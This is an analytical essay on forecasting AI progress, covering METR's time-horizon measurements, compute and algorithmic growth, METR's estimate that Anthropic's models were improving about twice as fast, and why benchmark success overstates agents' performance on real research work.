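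METR pointed out in an appendix to its original paper that artificial general intelligence could have an infinite time horizon. If an AI system has at least a 50% chance of success on every task that human experts can do, however long it takes them, its success rate won't fall below 50% at any task length. An exponential is finite on every date, so if such a system ever arrives, the long-run trend must be faster than exponential.

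METR's formula for the 50% time horizon, 2^(α/β) minutes, shows how this could happen. The table starts with the imaginary model from the previous section (α = 4 and β = 0.5) and lowers β, which makes the chance of success fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

| β | Success on a 256-minute task | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 0.25 | 88% | 1,092 hours |
| 0.1 | 96% | 2 million years |

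If a model steadily got better at recovering from its mistakes, its success rate might fall less and less with each doubling of task length, so its time horizon would grow explosively. But the same table weakens the argument for expecting equally explosive effects, because much of that growth comes from measuring ability in task length. Between the last two rows, the time horizon goes from about half a working year to longer than our species has existed, while success on a 256-minute task rises by only 8 percentage points.

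The argument from infinite horizons also depends on such a system arriving, and it doesn't establish when that would happen. The curve could turn upwards in 2027 or in 2070, and growth could stay exponential until shortly before then. The argument therefore doesn't support any particular forecast for the next few years.

Evidence from 2025 was mostly against the steeper curves. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that 50% time horizons might reach 8 hours by August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* showed an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about a ninth of the forecast.

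Then Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours at 80% success in early 2026. METR had changed its tasks and corrected its method between the two measurements, so the jump from 27 minutes was probably less sudden than it looks. Still, anyone who rejected the superexponential in December because of that one missed value would have had to reconsider a few months later.

Naam reports that, as a rule of thumb, the 80% time horizon doubles with every five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the index rises steadily, as he says it has for years, the time horizon has a constant doubling time and follows an ordinary exponential. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. By this rule, that is 3.4 doublings in 13 months, or about 115 days each, close to METR's latest rate. The rule comes from a limited set of older models, and an average over 13 months can't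 show whether the last doubling was faster than the first.

According to Naam, the original *AI 2027* curve implied that by November 2026 AI could complete tasks that take people months. Todd, using Anthropic's internal index, estimated 30 to 40 hours. That is far below the superexponential forecast but well above both S-curves that Ge and colleagues fitted. An exponential with a doubling time of about four months fits these results better than either kind of curve, although Todd's figure is an extrapolation from an index.

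### Why the doublings will end, and why that gives no date

Marcus objects to all long extrapolations of this kind, which he calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double in weight in its first four months, but nobody expects it to keep doubling every four months. A seven-pound baby that did would weigh a trillion pounds at about age twelve.

He is right that the doublings can't go on forever. He suggests several possible limits, including shortages of energy and chips. Methods that work for software and mathematics may not work for problems whose answers are hard to verify, and training models to do well on particular benchmarks may stop producing gains. He doesn't say when any of these limits will take effect.

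People can dismiss the forecast about the baby because they know how much adults weigh. There is no similar evidence about where the growth of AI systems will stop. Marcus's argument was just as valid when GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes, and the best horizon has since doubled about eight times.

The forecasts that matter most also require far fewer doublings than he rules out. A month of full-time work is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, and a 2,000-hour working year is 7. Growth could continue that far and still end long before the numbers became absurd.

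A sceptic has to put numbers on a limit to turn it into a forecast. Suppose that AI companies can afford 30 times as much computing power as they use now, and that each doubling of the time horizon requires doubling the computing power. Growth would stop after about five doublings. If each doubling required only 1.5 times as much computing power, growth could continue for more than eight doublings.

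### From five hours to a month of work

Even if growth stays exponential for the next few years, the forecast date depends heavily on the starting estimate and growth rate used. A working month of about 167 hours is five doublings from the 320 minutes that METR's January table gave for Claude Opus 4.5. The next table shows when models would reach a working month at METR's rates for models since 2024, 2023 and 2019, starting from that estimate or either end of its 95% interval.

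| Doubling time | Starting at 170 minutes | Starting at 320 minutes | Starting at 729 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | April 2027 | February 2027 | October 2026 |
| 131 days | January 2028 | September 2027 | April 2027 |
| 196 days | January 2029 | July 2028 | December 2027 |

The dates span more than two years, although every cell assumes the same kind of curve and uses figures from the same METR analysis. Dates in the middle column, where only the doubling time changes, differ by up to 17 months, and those in the middle row, where only the starting value changes, differ by up to nine. Starting from 320 minutes, METR's reported November doubling time of about 110 days would give May 2027.

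The errors in the starting value and the doubling time are connected. If Opus 4.5's true time horizon was lower than 320 minutes, a line fitted through it would also rise more slowly, making a longer doubling time more likely. METR's separate figures therefore can't be combined as if they were independent.

The starting value matters less for more distant targets, because its uncertainty adds or removes about one doubling at any distance, while an error in the doubling time affects every doubling. If the target is a working year of 2,000 hours and the starting value is 320 minutes, the fastest rate reaches it in December 2027 and the slowest in June 2030.

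## What drives a trend and whether it has sped up

The forecast dates above depend on a constant doubling time, but fitting a curve to past data doesn't show why the doubling time would stay constant. Forecasters therefore also study the inputs behind a trend, mainly computing power, better methods and research labour. Some of these have been growing severalfold a year. An input that grows fourfold every year is about 4,000 times larger after six years, so a trend that needs such growth can last only as long as companies can pay for it or find a substitute.

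### Compute, methods and people

AI companies use computing power, or compute, to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Serving customers does little to improve the next model, so total spending is only a rough guide to how much companies spend on research.

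Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic from about $40 billion a year to about $2.6 trillion. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks speeding up the production of compute would require dramatic economic changes. A single company can grow faster than the total supply of AI compute for a while by taking a larger share of it, since most of it probably doesn't go to the leading developers' models. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Fourfold growth therefore has a limit, but probably won't reach it in the next few months.

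Better chips also let companies do more with each test run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which affect how quickly a model works through a long task.

Algorithmic efficiency improves when new methods produce the same result with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in compute, this would have the same effect as increasing compute about 11-fold each year with unchanged methods.

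Companies have also hired more researchers. According to media reports, OpenAI's staff has been growing about 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's about threefold. AI assistance adds to research labour without adding to headcount, which makes that labour harder to measure.

Some inputs grow quickly for a few years only because they start small. Suppose a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning and increases that amount tenfold a year, while its total training compute grows fourfold. Reinforcement learning's share would rise 2.5-fold a year and reach 100% in about five years. After that, it could grow no faster than the total. Someone who extrapolated from the first few years would mistake a one-time shift in how compute is divided for a lasting growth rate.

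### How much a compute slowdown would matter

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker modelled this question in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, time horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and better algorithms depend on investment in compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. From this, the researchers derived that growth in time horizons should be proportional to growth in compute, with both measured on a logarithmic scale.

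A slowdown in spending would then slow the trend considerably. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, compute would double once a year instead of twice. A time horizon that had been doubling every 110 days would then double every 220, so five doublings would take about 18 months longer. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, Whitfill and colleagues found that a one-month horizon at 80% success would come seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

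That delay depends on two assumptions. The first is that AI systems cannot improve themselves through better software without more compute. The second is that time horizons grew at a constant rate up to 2025, although METR's doubling times shortened after 2023. If time horizons began growing faster without a matching rise in compute growth, the link between the two is weaker than the model assumes. Spending data from 2026 show no slowdown yet, so the prediction is still largely untested.

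### What a score costs

A graph of the best scores leaves out what each score cost. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks and found that the price of reaching a fixed score had fallen about 5- to 10-fold a year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between companies, they attributed about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms. But much of the progress in the best scores had come from models that cost more to run.

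Both trends can appear on the same benchmark. Suppose last year's best model scored 40% at $1 per task. This year's best scores 70% at $10 per task, and a smaller model reaches 40% for 15 cents. With a limit of $1 per task, this year's best score might be 55%. The usual graph would show a gain of 30 points, and one with a fixed budget would show a gain of 15. A company that wants to replace routine work would care most about the drop from $1 to 15 cents for the same score, which neither graph shows.

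The budget matters even more on problems where one success is enough. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 problems under a fixed budget and reportedly 5 across all attempts. A model with a 5% chance per attempt has a 51% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts and a 90% chance in 45. A mathematician with one important problem might pay for 45 attempts, so the higher count is useful. But plotting Astra's 5 next to an older model's result under a fixed budget would make the effect of extra spending look like an improvement in ability.

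### Testing for a change of slope

A breakpoint test compares one straight line with two lines that have different slopes and meet at some date. The test has to penalise the extra flexibility of the second slope, often with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is better:

BIC = *n* × ln(total squared error / *n*) + *k* × ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of data points and *k* the number of adjustable values. A break adds two values, its date and the second slope. With 20 models, that raises the penalty by 2 × ln 20, or about 6. The break must therefore cut the total squared error by at least 26% to be worth including.

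Picking the break date after looking at the graph can overstate the evidence for a break. A test's 5% false-alarm rate holds only for a date chosen in advance. Testing 20 dates on a steady trend would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. Tests of nearby dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. The economist Donald Andrews worked out a correction in 1993. It raises the threshold for a significant result from 3.84 to more than 8 when a single coefficient may change and the search covers the middle 70% of the data.

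Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024. It rose about 15 points a year, which implies about 8 points a year earlier. The exact month is uncertain, since OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model only that September. The higher rate has lasted. The best score rose 17 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year, so the public frontier shows little sign of a second speed-up.

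In a later study, Epoch AI backtested eight kinds of curve. It fitted each to the data up to a given date, checked the predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. On the three measures that showed acceleration, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. However, Epoch AI chose this split already knowing that reasoning models had done well.

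Several other accelerating curves predicted about as well, so the study doesn't establish a precise growth rate. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers. WeirdML V2, which showed no acceleration, gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have put less effort into training for those conditions.

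### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a more recent speed-up comes from inside one company, Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of whether AI was speeding up research there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free.

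Using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that pace, one year brings about as much progress as two years did earlier. If the time horizon doubles each time the index rises by a fixed number of points, its doubling time also falls by a factor of 1.9, for example from seven months to under four.

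The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 applies only to METR's main analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Most of the METR staff involved judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

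The estimate includes unreleased models, which The Indian Express lists as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Including them makes sense because a graph of only public models misses those a company hasn't released. But all the models then need to be dated the same way. If the graph showed the latest model three months before its release and older ones on their release dates, a year's progress would seem to take nine months. That alone would make growth look a third faster.

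METR also said it might have underestimated the speed-up, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact. But AECI may also exaggerate the improvement, because it mostly covers tasks with checkable answers.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's full report, which was originally about 100 pages long, and refused a small number of METR's requests for data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

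That concern is reasonable, but readers must then rely on METR's judgement. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff disagreed about it. It is mildly reassuring that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, as Zvi notes. He adds that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible.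 METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

Small differences around a twofold speedup matter because Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

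### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called that figure very uncertain. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would still have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR's case rests partly on ruling out one obvious explanation. It was confident that the company had not sped up the growth of its training compute. Interviews and surveys were also consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and made few fully autonomous contributions.

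The timing supports that description. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking the share of the company's research that AI performs. By Anthropic's figures, Claude led under 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI-led projects therefore can't explain an acceleration that began in October 2025, although AI assistance might. METR thought other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

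The figure from informal polls was much larger. Users of Anthropic's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's speed on some tasks can differ from a whole company's.

METR had good reason to distrust self-reports. In its early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, yet they believed they had worked faster. In a follow-up the next year, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably removed many of those who benefited most. METR (2026) thought developers were probably gaining more from AI by then, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

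### More researchers or more experiments

Even if AI made Anthropic's researchers much faster, they still needed compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and by AI. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both labour and compute makes it exactly twice as fast. By this formula, a genuine 12-fold rise in labour with no additional compute would make progress 3.9 times as fast, about twice the speed-up METR measured.

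The inputs were already growing quickly before the speed-up. In a year when compute quadruples and staff triples, the formula gives 3.4 times as much progress. Anthropic's benchmark gains did not grow that fast each year, so each further gain must have been taking more work. Only inputs growing faster than before can explain a speed-up. The next table shows several ways to reach 1.9, assuming all the extra labour came from AI.

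| Extra R&D compute | Extra labour needed | Share of speed-up from labour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 times | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 72% |
| 1.9 times | 1.9 times | 55% |
| 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 36% |

Tadepalli argues that faster researchers would give Anthropic a strong incentive to expand its R&D compute in proportion, as in the third row. If that is right, and METR is right that a fifth of the acceleration is unrelated to AI, labour's share falls to 44%, which roughly matches Tadepalli's conclusion that AI directly explains less than half of the acceleration.

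METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle how fast R&D compute grew, because R&D compute also includes experiments that never become a finished model. But Tadepalli's estimate depends on Anthropic's incentives, and a steady fourfold rise in the company's total spending doesn't show that its R&D compute grew unusually fast. The two sides also answer slightly different questions. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI was also an indirect cause of whatever that compute contributed.

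The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of inputs. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, they found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration, and they left open how much came from AI. This weakens the case for AI as the main cause. It doesn't make the acceleration less real, though a speed-up driven by spending would be harder to sustain.

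### A company catching up with its rivals

Naam also argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025, so it had room to catch up. If the best models improve by 15 points a year, a company that has been gaining 12 points a year and is 5 points behind must gain 20 to catch up within a year. That is 1.7 times its earlier rate, even though the leaders have not sped up.

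METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which included every developer, is consistent with Anthropic catching up to other developers. That explanation becomes weaker once Anthropic's internal models are ahead of everyone else's.

A change in the mix of companies can also bend a line for the whole industry. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. In this imaginary industry, company A triples every year and company B grows tenfold:

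| Year | Company A | Company B | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 3.6-fold |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 190 | 4.8-fold |
| 3 | 270 | 1,000 | 1,270 | 6.7-fold |

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grows faster every year, even though each company's own growth rate stays constant. A capability graph that shows only the best model can bend upward in the same way when a faster-improving company overtakes a slower one. Todd suggests watching what happens after Anthropic earns most of the revenue. If Anthropic keeps growing tenfold, the industry has sped up. If it slows to OpenAI's rate, the earlier acceleration came mostly from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

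### When faster research feeds on itself

If AI does speed up AI research, better models could help produce still better ones in a feedback loop. The loop may not keep accelerating, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose each new model lets researchers work 50% faster than the previous one did, but each improvement of the same size takes 30% more work than the last. Each improvement then takes about 13% less time than the one before. If each takes 70% more work instead, it takes about 13% longer, even though AI is helping just as much.

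Whether the loop speeds up or slows down can depend on compute. In Greenblatt's formula, making labour 50% more productive speeds up progress by only 25% if R&D compute stays fixed. If each improvement also takes 30% more work than the last, the loop would slow down by about 4% per round. Tadepalli therefore thinks his analysis favours regulations that restrict R&D compute.

METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its final assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the evidence on whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

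## Whether gains on tests carry over to real work

OpenAI and Google have published some figures on how often AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps) succeed at work the companies' staff give them. The agents do far worse on this work than their benchmark results suggest. Anthropic, by contrast, redacted much of METR's evidence.

### What a test leaves out

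METR warned from the start about "systematic differences" between its tasks and real ones, and Witkin quotes its list. A program scores every task, which restricts the form of the answer and reduces the need for judgement. The model works alone, so it never has to coordinate or compete with anyone. Few of the tasks require the model to use a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes.

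An agent that deletes the wrong data in a test fails one attempt, and the next attempt starts from a clean copy. In a company, the same mistake could set a team back a week. A cautious employer will therefore check an agent's work even if it is usually right, and benchmark scores don't include the time spent checking.

Automated tests can also pass work that a colleague would reject. In early 2026, METR had open-source maintainers review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and estimated that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

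AI models also usually start without the context an employee has, such as why the code looks the way it does and who to ask about it. METR's human testers lack that context too, which makes the test fair but lengthens the recorded times. In METR's original paper, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on a few of METR's own software issues.

The choice of tasks may also make models look more capable than they would on real work. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one to two years. Real work also includes tasks of the same length that models are much further from being able to do. METR's most extreme example is making coffee in the real world, where it puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 2 minutes. Even in office work, many tasks aren't well defined, self-contained and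 easy to verify, as the newsletter Understanding AI says most benchmark tasks are.

All this should lower performance on real work, but it need not slow improvement there. In its original paper, METR rated its tasks for "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. That is some evidence that the gap between tests and real work stays constant, though a program could score even the messiest tasks.

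### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

In November 2026 Naam used OpenAI's and Google's own data to estimate their models' 80% time horizon on real research tasks. His estimates were 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Based on the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, he estimated that the horizons should have been roughly 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long, and 6 hours for Google, 41 times as long.

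Google DeepMind's data, released with Gemini 4 Argon, cover only one period. OpenAI's more detailed data come from *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, and a November update with the same main title.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It left out attempts with uncertain outcomes, which could skew the success rate. For example, if 40 of 100 attempts succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

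Tasks counted as successes in September could have involved human help. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The November report gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. In October, that share was 46% for tasks estimated to take two to four hours and 35% for those estimated to take four to eight.

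The second of these numbers provides a check on Naam's claim that doesn't rely on his 16-minute figure. A model with an 80% horizon of about 9 hours should succeed on more than 80% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of them.

Some of those tasks were probably impossible. Researchers can give ambiguous instructions or ask for something nobody could do, and the agent's tools can break. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, so Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for them. But impossible tasks can't explain the whole difference, because they would have to make up 56% of all requests to turn an 80% success rate on feasible tasks into 35% overall.

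OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable ones in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. MIT Technology Review found that people disagree about how to interpret this gap.

One explanation is that the two sides measure human time differently. METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled person takes. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's lengths are based on its own experienced staff, 16 minutes of their time could equal 160 minutes on METR's scale. OpenAI's gap would then shrink from 33-fold to about 3-fold, and Google's from 41-fold to about 4-fold.

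Naam is right that a tenfold correction wouldn't close the 33-fold gap. On a logarithmic axis, though, it would remove about two-thirds of it, because 33-fold is about five doublings and tenfold is about 3.3. It's unclear how much of the correction applies, since OpenAI's description of "a human" doesn't specify how well that person knows the project.

People may also interrupt an agent during real work, whereas testers wait for it to finish. A researcher who sees the agent going wrong may step in after five minutes, and the attempt presumably no longer counts as autonomous, even if the agent would have recovered. The November figures would then understate what agents can do when left alone.

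### Whether the gap is growing

A constant gap would matter much less than a growing one. If the horizon on real work doubled every 3.6 months, the latest rate METR has reported for its tests, agents would close a 33-fold gap in about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend.

OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough check. The table uses METR's type of curve and places each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones.

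| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon barely changed, which fits Naam's claim. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 50% horizon grew more because success rose proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length.

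The 80% figures are also sensitive to small errors, because they come from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If success on the shorter group in October had been 48% instead of 46%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 26 minutes, twice the March figure. OpenAI groups its tasks by length, and results for short tasks should give a better estimate. Still, a claim that real-world progress is slow should hold at more than one success rate, and here the direct measurements roughly doubled or more.

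### When staff change what they hand over

The tasks in real work also aren't held fixed. Researchers who trust a new agent more may give it harder tasks, which can hide its improvement. Suppose an old agent succeeds on 80% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, and a new agent succeeds on 90% and 40%. If 90% of the old agent's tasks were routine but only 60% of the new agent's are, the overall success rate falls from 74% to 70%, although the new agent is better at both kinds.

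The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they delegated as models improved. In September, OpenAI had already written that staff were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often.

Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two tasks that each take three hours can differ greatly in difficulty. In the November breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions. They succeeded at only 35% of tasks launching training runs, 29% of tasks creating environments for training and evaluating models, and 25% of tasks involving code that runs finished models for users.

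The shift in the mix of tasks could also have made progress look faster than it was. OpenAI saw notable growth between January and August in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in that breakdown. If these tasks made up a larger share in October than in March, some of the rise from 23% to 46% may have come from a shift toward easier work.

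The published data can't show which effect was larger. The most direct test would be to save a sample of the March tasks, with their original files and instructions, and give them to the October agents. The sample would have some of the usual drawbacks of a benchmark, but it would compare the two generations on the same tasks.

### Work that no program can score

METR's November 2026 measurements included two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

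METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, according to Newsroom America, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if the bar is lower than the standard a design must meet for METR's staff to use it.

Models got better at designing evaluations but had not yet produced anything METR wanted. A few grades from human judges aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

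One possible reason for models' weak judgement about research directions is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks a program can check. The value of a research direction may take months to become clear, so companies can't easily train models on thousands of examples of good choices. If this is the main reason, progress on judgement will depend on how much training on checkable tasks improves it.

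METR has also tested models on a research problem with a clear score but no known solution. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR measured each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and the AI would achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper than the person only below that budget.

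METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models each started from the March 2026 record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

A person would gain about 4% for $10,000 at METR's rate, so the AI models were poor value at that budget. But METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and further gains may cost people more now that volunteers have found so many improvements. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. The two most successful models were older than GPT-6 Astra.

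Human scoring alone doesn't always produce a large gap. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes a 2025 test for which OpenAI asked experts with an average of 14 years' experience to design tasks from their own industries. The tasks took an expert four to seven hours on average. Other experts graded the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them, and people won only narrowly. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its newer GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts on about 71% of the tasks.

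AI lost mostly because it formatted work poorly or didn't follow instructions exactly, rather than because it invented facts. But each task came with a written brief, so the model didn't have to find out what the client wanted or notice that the request had changed. The results suggest that missing context and unclear goals may explain more of the gap than the lack of automatic scoring does.

### Task length outside software

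Mertens and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of occupations. They drew more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's job descriptions and collected over 17,000 ratings of AI answers from people who do those jobs. On tasks that take people three to four hours, AI models succeeded about 50% of the time in mid-2024 and about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

METR estimated time horizons of minutes for the models of mid-2024, so AI did better here than the time-horizon graph would suggest. The standard was lower, since workers judged whether an answer was good enough to use, and a text answer doesn't have to run without errors. Even so, where software tests are a poor guide to other work, AI can be better at that work than expected, as well as worse.

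Success also fell only slowly as tasks got longer, so the time a task takes a person was a poor predictor of success. A time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, then means little. If each doubling of task length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.1, a rise in success from 50% to 65% would make the horizon 73 times as long. The success rate itself would be more useful to a manager.

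### When an unreliable agent still saves time

An agent doesn't have to succeed 80% of the time to be useful. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour, and it takes 15 minutes to instruct an agent and check its work. If the agent fails, the employee does the whole task. The average time is then:

15 minutes + failure rate × 60 minutes

If a task takes a person an hour, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 15 minutes, delegating saves time on average when the agent succeeds more than 25% of the time. At OpenAI's 46% success rate, the person spends about 47 minutes on average, including redoing the task when the agent fails, which saves about a fifth of the time. If instructing and checking take 45 minutes, the agent needs to succeed more than 75% of the time, so a long report full of subtle claims may be a bad task to delegate even to a fairly good agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI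 claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

This helps explain why OpenAI's researchers value their coding agents so highly even though the agents' 80% time horizon is measured in minutes. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

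People can misjudge how much AI helps them at work. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether 16 developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%.

The developers' familiarity with their projects could explain why the result seems to conflict with the time-horizon graph. The tasks took them about two hours on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. But if an outsider would have needed 5 to 18 times as long, a two-hour task would count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale, far beyond what the model could do. The two findings would then be consistent, and the trial would mainly show that AI was little help to people who already knew the code.

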